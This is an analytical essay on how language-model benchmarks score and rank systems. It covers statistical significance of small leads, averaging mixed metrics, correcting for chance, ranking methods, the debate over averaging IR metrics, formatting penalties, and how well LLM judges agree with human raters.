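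On questions with set answers, Seed-1.8 got 16 exactly right and o4-mini got 7. McNemar's test, a paired test for right-or-wrong scores, uses only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong. If Seed-1.8 also got all seven of o4-mini's questions right, the split would be 9 to 0. A split that uneven would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time if the systems were equally good. If they got none of the same questions right, the split would be 16 to 7, and the probability would be 9%. The probability falls below 5% if both got at least three of the same questions right, which seems likely because some questions are easier than others.

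The F1 difference in this reversal is less certain. The 6.3-point gap is smaller than the margin of error for an unpaired comparison, which is at least 9 points even with the smallest variation between questions that the averages allow. A paired test might find a real difference, but the averages aren't enough to run one.

The metric's effect on the gap between the two models is clearer than whether they change places. Seed-1.8 is 18 points ahead of o4-mini on exact match and 6 behind on F1, so changing the metric moves the gap by 24 points. The margin of error on that shift is at most about 18 points, provided the two systems don't tend to do well on opposite questions. Switching to F1 therefore does seem to help o4-mini relative to Seed-1.8, though o4-mini might not be the better system by F1. The shift may be overstated, because this is the most extreme of 120 pairs and the most extreme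 gap is usually partly luck.

The change of leader on GISA's tables is much weaker evidence, because the two systems are too close to rank by either exact match or item F1. Claude got 33 of the 253 tables exactly right and Qwen3-Max got 27. McNemar's test would find this difference significant at the 5% level only if Claude's 33 included all 27 of the tables Qwen3-Max got right, which is very unlikely. On item F1, Qwen3-Max leads by 1.7 points. If scores on single tables had a standard deviation of 30 points and the two systems' scores had a correlation of 0.5, the 95% margin of error on that lead would be 3.7 points.

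The three leaders on the goal-oriented tasks in *SGR-Bench* have even smaller leads over second place: 2.1 points on row F1, 2.8 on item F1 and 0.9 on order. Each of the 50 tasks is worth two points, so one or two tasks could produce any of these leads.

The scores may also rest on far fewer than 50 tasks. Many of the published order scores are elevenths written as percentages, such as 90.91 (10/11), 81.82 (9/11), 45.45 (5/11) and 27.27 (3/11). Averages over 50 tasks would very rarely produce so many of these, which suggests that each half of the results covers about 11 tasks. The error audit used 22 tasks, which is consistent with two halves of 11. In that case one task is worth about nine points, so none of the three leads is meaningful.

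The constraint-guided tasks, which word the same problems differently, support the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 leads on all three metrics, with 45.48 on rows, 68.22 on items and 90.91 on order. It also leads on all three when the two halves are combined.

Rewording the tasks changes the ranking about as much as changing the metric does. The rank correlation between the constraint-guided and goal-oriented results, again calculated here, is 0.85 for row F1 and 0.82 for both item F1 and order. The correlation between row F1 and item F1 is 0.95 on the constraint-guided tasks but 0.68 on the goal-oriented ones. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the metrics alone account for the difference in rankings.

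One reversal does appear in both halves of *SGR-Bench*. OpenAI Deep Research beats GLM-5.1 on row F1 but loses to it on item F1 under either wording. This is some evidence that the two models consistently differ in the kinds of errors they make, but it is weaker than a repeat on new problems would be, because both halves use the same problems.

In *TopBench*, the NDCG lead of 0.0001 is too small to matter in practice. The same two models differ more in tau, but the averages don't show how much tau varies from query to query, so we can't tell whether that difference is meaningful.

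A gap that could be noise doesn't show that two systems are equal. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) states this caveat explicitly, having compared its method for shortening prompts with the strongest alternatives and found 47 of 56 comparisons inconclusive. A larger test might have found real differences in either direction.

### Where the metrics agree

Metrics agree most when systems differ greatly. On GISA's tables, the same five systems fill the bottom five places by exact match, row F1 and item F1, though in different orders. On the goal-oriented tasks in *SGR-Bench*, the same four systems fill the bottom four places on all three metrics.

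Some of these gaps are too large to be noise. Claude 4.5 Sonnet with thinking beats Qwen3-235B by 8.7 points on GISA's exact match for tables, where even the unpaired margin is about 5. It leads by more than 21 points on both F1 scores, where the margin is at most about 9. Someone choosing between these two systems would pick the same one with any of the three metrics.

Small changes to a formula also tend to affect rankings less than a change in what the formula counts. For questions with a numerical answer, *TopBench* combines the accuracy of the model's single estimate with the IoU of its predicted range and a reference range, and penalises ranges that are too wide. The researchers varied the weight of the single estimate from 0.2 to 0.8, along with the penalty settings. The top model never changed, and the rankings had an average correlation of at least 0.99 with the original.

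*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found a similar contrast on tests where a language model checks answers against a reference. Changing the grading method lowered the ranks of Llama-4-Maverick and Qwen3-32B considerably on one benchmark, but replacing the checking model caused only small changes in rank, none of them significant.

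## Whether scores from different metrics can be compared or averaged

LongBench Pro turns 1,500 questions and six kinds of score into one figure per model. Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 73.42, GPT-5 gets 72.61 and Claude Sonnet 4 gets 69.87. Chen and colleagues average over all the questions, so each of their 25 equally sized tasks makes up 4% of the result. Adding up the tasks gives each metric's share:

| Metric | Share of the headline score | Points from guessing |
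|---|---|---|
| F1 | 32% | Few |
| SubEM | 24% | Few |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 16% | About 4 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 12% | 6 |
| NDCG | 8% | 0 to 7 |
| Summary score | 8% | Unclear |

The last column estimates the score of a program that followed the answer format without using the documents. It would get about 10 points from the multiple-choice and pairwise questions alone. The weakest of the 46 models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scored 12.58 when prompted to reason.

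Averaging is still useful because someone choosing a model wants one figure. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, so none can dominate the average just because of its units. Averaging over every task also makes it harder to select flattering results. *With Argus Eyes* (2026), a paper on documents that search systems tend to miss, averages NDCG over every task in each benchmark so that the result depends less on which tasks the main paper displays. It also reports each task's score.

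Yen and colleagues found that, across 59 models, scores on HELMET's seven task categories had low correlations with each other, so a benchmark with only one category would miss much of what the others measure. The low correlations also make an average harder to interpret, because two models with the same average may be good at quite different things.

### The same number for different answers

A score of 0.80 can describe different answers under different metrics. Under F1, the answer could be a list with four of the five right items and one wrong one, while under pairwise accuracy it could be a list of five with two pairs out of order. Under NDCG, if the model already has the five items and only has to order them, 0.80 is worse than the 0.86 that a random order gets on average.

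The metrics also differ in how far they spread models apart, which affects an average as much as the official weights do. Cui, Shamsi and colleagues (2025), in *CURIE*, combine an especially mixed set of scores. Their benchmark has 580 scientific problems in ten tasks, and each task gets a tenth of the weight:

- One task asks for the area that a map covers and uses the IoU of two boxes.
- One asks for a protein's amino acid sequence and uses the share of positions that match.
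- Three ask for records from scientific papers and use F1, with a language model pairing up the records.
- Five use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps.

The six closed models score between 23 and 30 on listing the datasets behind a geographical study, and between 0 and 56 on the protein sequence task. Gemini 2.0 Flash beats Claude 3 Opus by 1 point on the first task and 27 on the second, which adds 0.1 and 2.7 points to its lead in the ten-task average. Excluding one task that asks for code, the other nine contribute about 3.5 points to that lead, and more than three quarters of this comes from the protein task.

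That may reflect a real difference in ability, since Gemini 2.0 Flash solved about half the protein problems by writing a working program. But a difference of the same size might not have shown up with another metric. Cui and colleagues also tried BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words rather than the words themselves. On three tasks about simulating materials, all nine models had BERTScores between 0.75 and 0.80, while the highest ROUGE-L score was about 1.7 times the lowest.

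### Correcting for chance

One partial remedy is to measure each score from the level that guessing would reach:

$$\text{corrected score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}$$

Random answers now average 0, and a perfect answer still scores 1. The psychologist Jacob Cohen used the same formula in 1960 to measure how well two raters agree.

With five known items, an NDCG of 0.95 becomes 0.64 and a pairwise accuracy of 0.90 becomes 0.80, so the higher score becomes the lower one. The table shows the effect on several orderings, using linear gains for NDCG:

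| Answer | NDCG | Corrected | Pairwise accuracy | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last two items swapped | 0.996 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| First two items swapped | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Random order, on average | 0.86 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| All items reversed | 0.72 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

For pairwise accuracy, the corrected score is Kendall's tau. The two corrected scales agree on a perfect list, a random one and a reversed one. They still disagree on the lists in between, because the correction removes the credit a random list would get but doesn't change what each metric measures.

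The correction also depends on what counts as a random answer. The chance score of 0.86 assumes a random ordering of the five correct items. If a random answer could be any five of 30 candidates, chance would fall to 0.14, and an NDCG of 0.95 would be corrected to 0.94. If the model had to find the items in a long document, chance would be close to 0 and the correction would barely change the score.

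Even multiple choice has this problem. LongBench Pro's annotators had to make the sample answer in each prompt a wrong one, so on a question with four options, a guesser that avoids the sample's letter is right a third of the time rather than a quarter. One legal question allows only "support" and "don't support", and its sample shows "support", so a guesser that avoids the sample is always right if the annotators followed their own rule. (SubEM scores this question, so if the reference had been "support", both answers would have passed.)

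Blank answers are also a problem. They score 0, which is well below chance on an ordering task, so the correction makes them negative. On the five-item NDCG task, a blank becomes −6.2 and cancels out six perfect answers. A benchmark could raise all negative scores to 0, but then guessing would again average above 0, because unlucky guesses would no longer offset lucky ones. On five-item pairwise questions, a guesser would average 0.16.

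Finally, the correction magnifies noise. For NDCG with five known items, it multiplies every difference between scores by about seven, including differences due to luck, so a task that barely affected the average can dominate it. Suppose one model scores 0.90 on NDCG and 0.70 on F1, and another scores 0.95 and 0.62. The first model has the higher average, 0.80 to 0.785. After the correction, the second leads 0.63 to 0.49.

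### Whether models are worse at aggregation

Chen and colleagues report averages above 80 for retrieval and sequencing and 57.72 for aggregation, and conclude from these that models locate information much better than they combine it. The aggregation average combines one task scored with SubEM, one with F1 and one with pairwise accuracy. Correcting for chance gives a rough idea of how much of the gap comes from the metrics.

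The sequencing result is easier to check because it uses pairwise accuracy, where chance is always 0.5. Its average of 80 becomes 60 after the correction for chance. The corrected aggregation average depends on how models did on its pairwise task, sorting words by frequency. Assuming that guessing scores zero on the other two tasks, aggregation falls to about 51 if models averaged 80 on the sorting task, and to about 44 if they averaged 60. The original gap of 22 points shrinks to 9 or 16, so the difference in metrics probably accounts for a good part of the gap but not all of it.

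Retrieval uses NDCG and is harder to correct for chance, since the model has to find the items before it can sort them. A random answer would score close to 0, so an average above 80 suggests that models find most of the items. But a model that finds them all and returns them in random order can score above 80, so the average is weak evidence of how well models sort.

SubEM may be too harsh on aggregation tasks. In one example, the model sorts eight documents into three groups and reports each group's percentage. If it puts seven documents in the right group and one in the wrong group, two of the three percentages are wrong. It then gets a third of the marks if the program scores each line separately, or none if every line has to match. A model that makes two mistakes can also get full marks if they cancel out.

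How Chen and colleagues selected questions could widen the gap further. They generally kept a question only if at least one of five strong models got it wrong. If "wrong" means anything short of perfect, they could have kept an ordering question because one model swapped two neighbouring items, which would still score 0.97 on a list of nine. They would keep a question whose answer is a single number only if at least one model would score 0 on it.

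The task names also don't cleanly separate finding information from combining it. In one retrieval example, the model must list every review with at least 50 votes, sorted by votes, which involves combining information from the whole document. In one aggregation example, it must list the first three software reviews, which mostly involves finding them.

Having the models' answers to each question would settle most of this. Scoring the retrieval answers with F1 would put them on the same scale as the aggregation task that asks for items in a category. Sequencing and word-frequency sorting already share a metric, so their separate averages would be directly comparable. It would also help to know how often each task's answers were completely correct, and how well people do on the same questions. If aggregation scores were still far lower, the conclusion would be much stronger.

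Correcting for chance can also widen a gap. Chen and colleagues report an average F1 of 63.47 on matching statements to their sources, and below 55 on multiple-choice questions about documents. With four options, the correction lowers 55 to 40, so the gap grows from at least 8 points to at least 23.

### Averaging ranks instead of scores

Another remedy is to rank the models on each task and average the ranks. The size of a lead then no longer matters, so a metric with a wide spread can't dominate. This table does it for the closed models in CURIE, using the published scores for the same nine tasks as before:

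| Model | Average score | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.1 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 30.2 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.3 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 26.1 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 15.9 | 5.2 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro ranks above Gemini 1.5 Flash by average score because it leads by 14 points on proteins, but Flash ranks higher by number of tasks won, with the better score on five of the nine. Cui and colleagues consider the differences between most closed models insignificant, so neither ranking is reliable.

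Ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores, which may matter. Gemini 2.0 Flash leads Claude 3 Opus by half a point on one task and by 27 points on another, but both leads count the same unless a third model scores between the two. Ranks also depend on which other models are in the table. Removing Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Opus gives the two Gemini 1.5 models the same mean rank, although their scores don't change.

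A win rate, the share of tasks on which one model beats another, avoids this dependence when it compares only two models. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash beats Claude 3 Opus on seven of the nine tasks. Averaging a model's win rates against all the others brings the dependence back, because that average is a rescaled mean rank.

Reporting every task separately avoids all these choices, but few people will read the full table. It works best alongside an average, as in *With Argus Eyes*, so that readers can see which tasks produced the lead.

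### Dividing by a score on short inputs

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, want to separate how well a model handles long inputs from how good it is at the task in general. Their LongScore compares a model's score $S_l$ at input length $l$ with its score $B$ on short inputs:

$$\text{LongScore}_l=\frac{S_l-B}{B}$$

They applied it to published results from RULER, a set of synthetic tasks with adjustable input lengths. The short inputs have 4,000 tokens, and the long ones have between 8,000 and 128,000.

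| Model | Short inputs | Long inputs, average | LongScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5 | 88.2 | −8.6% |
| Yi 34B | 93.3 | 86.3 | −7.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 93.3 | 79.1 | −15.1% |
| LWM 7B | 82.3 | 70.8 | −13.9% |

Yi overtakes Llama, and LWM overtakes Phi-3. Both changes match the results at 128,000 tokens, where Yi leads Llama 77.3 to 66.6 and LWM leads Phi-3 65.0 to 46.1. But the raw scores at that length already show the same order, and they are more useful to someone who works with documents that long.

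LongScore measures how much a model's performance drops as inputs get longer, not how well it performs on long inputs. On 100-LongBench, Llama 3.2 1B ranks above Qwen2.5-14B by LongScore because its performance drops by 28.8% rather than 31.1%, though its average on long inputs is only half as high (20.4 against 40.7). Yang and colleagues also warn that LongScore fluctuates when a model's base score is low. For example, a two-point gain is 2.5% of a base score of 80 but 50% of a base score of 4.

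Dividing the change in a score by the original score makes different metrics more comparable if their scores differ only by a constant factor, but it doesn't remove the points a model can get by guessing. If a model loses all its ability to sort, its pairwise accuracy might fall from 0.90 to 0.50, the score expected from guessing, which gives a LongScore of −44%. A model that loses all its ability to find items could fall from 0.90 to 0 on F1, a LongScore of −100%. Correcting the pairwise scores for chance before dividing would give −100% in both cases.

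### The dispute over averaging

Researchers in information retrieval disagree about whether it's valid to average even a single metric such as NDCG. Averaging over search queries is established practice, as *Evaluation of Temporal Change in IR Test Collections* (2024) notes, but it means good results on one query can offset poor results on another.

The objection goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who classified scales of measurement in 1946. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values means anything. A patient whose pain rating drops from eight to four is in less pain, but not necessarily half as much. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences mean the same thing anywhere on the scale. Stevens held that averages require at least an interval scale.

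Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, argue that many popular metrics, including discounted cumulative gain, shouldn't be averaged because their possible values aren't equally spaced. They illustrate the problem with reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first relevant result is in first place, 1/2 if it's second, and so on. Suppose one system finds its first relevant result in places 1 and 4 on two queries, and another finds it in place 2 both times. The first system has the better average reciprocal rank (0.625 versus 0.5), but the second has the better average place (2 versus 2.5).

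One proposal is to put a metric's possible values in order and replace them with equally spaced ones. Applying this to several metrics on standard search collections changed about 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly.

Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, replies that a metric's values can be averaged if there is a justification for them, even if they aren't equally spaced. He imagines a university whose four ranks of professor earn $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The average salary is meaningful despite the uneven steps, although the average rank is not. Likewise, averaging NDCG makes sense if its values reflect how useful the rankings are to readers. Equal spacing can make a metric less realistic. With reciprocal rank, for example, it would penalize moving the first relevant result from first place to second as much as moving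 it from 99th to 100th.

In *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022), Ferrante and colleagues accept that user satisfaction is the ultimate goal but maintain that the properties of the scale matter. *An Intrinsic Framework of Information Retrieval Evaluation Measures* (2023) also takes the strict view that only metrics with equally spaced values are interval scales. By that rule, pairwise accuracy on five items is an interval scale, because its possible values are 0.1 apart, but NDCG is not.

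Moffat has the better argument about spacing, because a reader may well care more about some steps than others. But his defence doesn't extend to a headline score that mixes metrics. He says that averages from two different metrics must not be compared, because each metric rests on its own assumptions about value. Adding them together requires deciding how much a point on one metric is worth on the other. LongBench Pro's average implicitly treats a tenth of a point of NDCG as worth a tenth of a point of F1, and Chen and colleagues give no argument for doing so.

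Averaging over queries can cause problems even for simple metrics. When Ferrante and colleagues ranked systems on one query at a time, precision and recall always gave the same order. After they averaged the scores over queries, the two orders differed, with a Kendall's tau of only 0.86. Recall divides by the number of relevant documents, which changes from query to query, so Ferrante and colleagues argue that averaging it combines values that aren't comparable.

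They also quote a test from Stephen Robertson, another retrieval researcher, who suggested checking whether a conclusion still holds when the scores are transformed in different ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead of 61 points over Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on LongBench Pro would hold under any reasonable transformation, but its lead of 0.81 points over GPT-5 is much less secure. If GPT-5 were seven points ahead on the pairwise questions, correcting the scores on those questions for chance would put it first overall.

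## Formatting errors and language models as judges

A model can get every fact in a table right and still score 0. The country table used earlier has three rows and the columns Country, Capital and Currency. Suppose a model fills in all nine cells correctly but writes "Money" above the last column or "Nation" above the first:

| Wrong header | Exact match | Row F1 | Cell F1 | SubEM, share of values found |
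|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Money" for "Currency" | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| "Nation" for "Country" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A program that labels each cell with its column name finds no "Currency" column in the first answer, so it counts three cells as missing and three as extra, and no row fully matches. In the second answer, the program can't find the column that identifies the rows, so it can't pair any of them. SubEM ignores headers and finds all nine values in both answers.

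Researchers disagree about whether an answer with the right content should lose marks for a wrong label. They also disagree about whether to score answers with a fixed rule, which would mark "Money" as a mismatch for "Currency", or with a language model, which can identify that the two words mean the same thing here.

### Whether format is part of the task

The argument for deducting marks is that the question specified the format. Software that imports a table usually looks up columns by name, so it can't use a table with the wrong names. GISA's table questions all give the exact column names, and its program already allows for small differences. It ignores capitalization and spaces in headers, and removes currency symbols, thousands separators and stray asterisks from cells.

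The argument against marking formatting errors as wrong is that a web search benchmark then also measures how well a model copies labels. Wolff and Hulsebos (2025) add in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* that forced answer formats are brittle, especially with small models, which may produce slightly malformed output.

For GISA, Zhu and colleagues reviewed 50 failures of the best system they tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet with thinking. Instruction-following errors, such as wrong table headers, were the largest single category, at 31.7% of the errors. Three kinds of search error together made up 49.2%, mistakes in extracting information from pages 15.9%, and misunderstood questions 3.2%.

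These percentages are shares of errors, and one failed answer can contain several. They are consistent with 63 errors, 20 of them in instruction-following. If each answer counts at most once per category, 20 of the 50 answers had an instruction-following error. At most 13 answers can have had more than one kind of error, so at least seven failed only because they didn't follow instructions.

If the 50 failures are typical, forgiving every instruction-following error would raise this system's exact match from 19% to between 31% and 52%. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, and some of these errors may be more than cosmetic. But even a rise to 31% would be larger than the gap between the best and second-best systems.

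Zhu and colleagues also blame poor instruction-following for many formatting errors by two commercial products, OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research and Perplexity Sonar Pro Search. Google Search AI Mode did best of the commercial systems, but the researchers collected its answers by hand and converted them to the right file format, while the other products' answers came straight from an automated interface. That conversion may explain part of its small lead over those products.

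### Reporting format and content separately

A benchmark can publish separate scores for format and content. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) does this for 21 models that extract information from text, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. The models must answer in JSON, a text format in which each value belongs to a named field. Each question comes with a schema that specifies the required fields and the type of value in each.

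An answer may fail to parse, meaning that a program can't read it as JSON. It may parse but break the schema, for example by leaving out a required field, or it may follow the schema but contain wrong values. On 5,000 text questions, 19 of the 21 models gave answers that didn't parse less than 2% of the time, but GPT-OSS-20B did so 13.2% of the time.

The table gives some of the text results, in which questions with more complex schemas count for more. The third column of figures is value accuracy divided by the share of valid responses.

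| Model | Valid JSON that fits the schema | Values correct | Values correct in valid responses | Whole response correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 85.4% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.97% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 48.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 79.8% | 84.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 79.5% | 80.5% | 41.2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 90.9% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 38.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8% | 69.3% | 80.8% | 37.6% |

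GPT-5.4 almost always produces a valid response, but fewer than half of its responses are entirely correct. For most of these models, wrong values are a much bigger problem than broken formats.

The published value scores still depend on format, though, because the program sets a response's value accuracy to 0 if it fails to parse or breaks the schema. When only valid responses are counted, GPT-OSS-20B rises from last place to 13th, just above GPT-5. That doesn't prove it is better at finding values, because its invalid responses may have been on harder questions. But much of its trouble is with punctuation and brackets, and a reader who saw only the 69.3% would probably conclude that it extracts information badly.

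Developers can also have the model's provider enforce the schema while the model writes. On the meeting transcripts, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of valid responses from 86.0% to 95.6% and its value accuracy from 23.7% to 27.0%. If the extra valid responses were as accurate as the rest, they would account for most of the gain in value accuracy. For unclear reasons, enforcement lowered GPT-5.4's share of valid responses from 86.9% to 80.8%.

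Combining the scores brings the original problem back. The benchmark's overall score averages seven measures, four of which are about structure. GPT-5.4 ranks first overall, although it is third on values and sixth on fully correct responses. (The benchmark comes from JigsawStack, a company whose own model, Interfaze-Beta, ranks sixth overall.)

### What a fixed rule can't recognise

"Values correct" in that benchmark means an exact match, which leads to the second disagreement. The program gives 0 for "United States" when the reference is "American". It also compares items in every list by position, so a model that leaves out the first action item from a meeting can have all the later ones marked wrong. One sample question requires a field called "reasoning". If the reference contains text for that field, almost any other wording would count as an error.

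Singh and colleagues also report a softer score, which is F1 over the words in each value. It gives partial credit, but not always to the better answer:

| Reference | Model's value | Exact match | Word F1 | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 35 years | 25 to 35 | 0 | 0.57 | No |
| December 1st | First of December | 0 | 0.40 | Yes |

The first answer gives the wrong age range for a product's customers, but it shares more words with its reference than the second answer, which is a correct date. A rule for dates would fix the second case, and a benchmark can add many such rules, but it can't easily add one for every way of describing a job or a symptom.

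Fixed rules still have the advantages of being repeatable and cheap, and anyone can read the code to see why an answer lost marks. A judge may change its verdict when someone rewords its prompt. If a company updates or withdraws the model behind it, nobody can reproduce the old scores. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) also cites evidence that judges are biased by an answer's length and position.

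The argument for using a language model as a judge is that it can recognise synonyms, converted units and different layouts of the same table without a rule for each. Researchers can test whether it does so reliably by comparing its scores with people's.

### How well judges agree with people

The best evidence on tables comes from *Beyond String Matching* (Horn and Keuper, 2026), a study of systems that extract tables from PDF files. Three people each rated the same 518 pairs of original and extracted tables from 0 to 10, according to whether the extracted table preserved all the values, headers and links between them. Horn and Keuper then compared the average ratings with TEDS and GriTS, the tree and grid scores described earlier, and with ratings from eight language models.

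| Scorer | Correlation with human ratings | Cost per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GriTS, layout | 0.63 | – |
| TEDS | 0.68 | – |
| GriTS, text | 0.70 | – |
| Mistral Small | 0.76 | $0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.78 | $0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.81 | $0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.92 | $0.78 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.93 | $0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | $7.60 |

Even the weakest judge did better than TEDS and GriTS, and the cheapest judge performed nearly as well as the most expensive one.

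One example shows why the rules did badly. An extracted table turned −2.8 into 2.8 and replaced a dash for "no value" with "N/A". The missing minus sign makes the number false, but TEDS gives it a penalty of only 0.25 because one character of four changed. It penalizes the harmless "N/A" by 1 because the cell's entire text changed.

The choice of scorer also changes which extraction system ranks first. Mistral OCR 3 ranks first of the 21 systems by TEDS but fourth by Gemma's ratings, where Gemini 3 Pro leads. MinerU2.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B tie on TEDS at 0.78, but Gemma's ratings for them are 6.5 and 8.4 out of 10.

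Claude Opus's correlation with the human raters may be inflated because it had suggested possible errors to them, which could have pulled their ratings towards its own. The effect was probably small, since the other leading judges made no suggestions and their correlations were nearly as high. The leading judges also agreed with one another more closely than the human raters did, which Horn and Keuper read as a sign of shared assumptions. Correlation doesn't detect uniform leniency, because adding two points to every rating a judge gave would leave it unchanged.

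The best prompt also differed between judges. The original prompt told each judge to list up to five errors before giving a score. Without that step, the smaller Gemma model's correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.78, while Mistral Small's rose from 0.76 to 0.84.

The study also compares language model judges to layout-sensitive rules on a task where layouts vary a lot. It didn't test the row and cell F1 scores that benchmarks use when they specify the columns in advance. Careful cleaning rules might do much better on those benchmarks.

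### Which way a judge errs

Wolff and Hulsebos tested a judge on the simpler task of deciding whether a written answer contains the right value. They generated 350 answers to questions about tables. Half were meant to be correct, and for the other half the researchers swapped the right value for another from the same column. People checked the answers, and then the judge, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, answered yes or no for each. It accepted 95.8% of the correct answers and rejected 98% of the incorrect ones. (The paper's results table puts the second figure at 99.2%.)

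Older automatic measures gave right and wrong answers nearly the same score here. BERTScore gave 0.83 to an answer that correctly put a city's population at 1,375, and 0.81 to one that put it at 45,000.

A judge with these error rates slightly underrates strong models. If a model is right $p$ of the time, the judge will report

$$0.958\,p+0.02\,(1-p)$$

A model that is right 90% of the time would score 86.4%, and one that is right 30% of the time would score 30.1%. Researchers who know the judge's error rates can reverse the formula to recover the model's true accuracy, but only if those rates apply to the answers being judged.

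In *MEMLENS*, nearly all of the judge's errors were wrong answers that it accepted, so it overrated models. A value from another row is easier to recognize as wrong than an ordering with two events swapped or a list with one item missing, so the wrong answers in the 2025 test were probably easier to reject than many that real models give.

A yes-or-no verdict also has no place for an answer that is partly right. Yotkova and colleagues put answers into eight classes instead. From best to worst, with some classes tied or nearly so, they are:

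- exact matches
- the same answer in other words
- other answers that are also correct
- correct answers with true additions
- partial answers
- correct answers with false additions
- other wrong answers
- answers that contradict the reference or the question

In the running example, the short answer "P, Q" is partial and the padded answer is correct with false additions, so the short answer ranks higher. SubEM, by contrast, gives the padded answer full marks. The researchers say users can reorder neighbouring classes, such as partial answers and answers with true additions.

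They also offer an alternative to both fixed rules and large judges. Their metric, CAP, turns the reference and the answer into full statements, $r$ and $a$. A small model then estimates whether each statement follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The score is

$$\text{CAP}=0.85\,D(r\to a)+0.15\,D(a\to r)$$

where $D$ is the probability that the second statement follows from the first, plus 0.3 times the probability of "neither".

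If the small model were completely certain, a partial answer would score 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.895, because the reference implies the answer but the answer doesn't imply the whole reference. An answer with additions would score 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.405, because the reference implies the answer's core but neither implies nor contradicts the rest. True and false additions would both score 0.405, so CAP would violate the researchers' own ranking in this ideal case. In their tests, an answer with true additions outscored one with false additions about 69% of the time (chance is 50%). Any judge given only the reference has this difficulty, because the reference can't confirm or refute an extra claim.

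Across all classes, CAP scored the better of two answers higher 77.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% to 61.1% for five older metrics. Yotkova and colleagues didn't include a language-model judge in that comparison. Another language model produced most of the class labels, although human labels for 1,638 examples agreed fairly well with the model's labels.

### Letting a model match and a formula count

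A benchmark can also use a language model only to judge whether two short pieces of text mean the same thing, then use an ordinary formula to turn those judgments into a score.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TableEval*, a benchmark of 2,325 questions about tables, compared this hybrid with a judge that rates the whole answer. In the hybrid, called SEAT, the model extracts the answer to each part of a question and marks whether it matches the reference. A program then computes F1. People rated a random 5% of the samples from 1 to 10, with these correlations:

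| Scorer | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the whole answer | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SEAT | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Ordinary F1 had a correlation of only 0.18, and ROUGE-L reached 0.61. The models answered in sentences and the references were short, so F1's penalty for extra words presumably explains much of its low correlation. SEAT did better than whole-answer ratings with all three models, which suggests that models judge more accurately when the question is narrow.

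Zhong and colleagues apply the same idea to cells in AOE, their benchmark on building tables from long documents. GPT-4o gives pairs of cells partial scores, which go into the F1 formula given earlier. To find those pairs, a language model first maps the answer's column names to the reference's, so that "Reporting Period" can match "Fiscal Year". A program then pairs rows whose keys are identical, and a model looks for matches among the remaining rows.

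Suppose a model returns the country table with the header "Nation", misspells Kenya as "Kenia", writes "Japanese yen" for "yen", and lists Kenya's currency as the Ugandan shilling. A strict program can't find the key column and scores the table 0. The hybrid should accept the first three differences and reject only the last, which gives a cell F1 of 16/18, or 0.89. Anyone can then check which cell was marked wrong.

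AOE also has a judge rate each table as a whole. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ties for second of 12 models on cell F1 but comes tenth on the whole-table rating. The ratings are also much higher than the cell scores, at 69 to 76 out of 100 compared with 37% to 43%, partly because the accuracy of the contents makes up only 30% of the rating. The rest covers understanding the request, choosing the columns and following the format.

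The hybrid method is still subject to a judge's errors, but on a smaller scale. Two judges' scores for 6,866 cells had a correlation of 0.91. When one judge scored the same cells eight times, the variance was at most 0.03, or a standard deviation of up to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random errors of that size mostly cancel out over a large table, but consistent leniency doesn't. The method also needs many more judgments than rating whole tables, because AOE's 447 tables contain more than 14,000 cells.

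A judge's written instructions can have loopholes, just as a fixed rule can. When a cell contains a list that doesn't fully match the reference, AOE's judge multiplies the share of reference items found by 0.8. If the reference lists three articles of law and the model gives one of them plus a wrong one, the cell scores 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.27, the same as it would without the wrong article. A model that listed all three articles and 20 wrong ones would score 0.8. Adding guesses to a cell can therefore still raise its score, as it does under SubEM, but only up to 0.8.

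Matching cells by meaning doesn't help if the table has a different structure. In an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose its own columns for a medical table and gave each patient a row, with accurate details such as age and sex. The reference grouped the patients and shared only two columns with the answer, so the cell F1 was 0. When the researchers supplied the column names, the same model scored 0.64.

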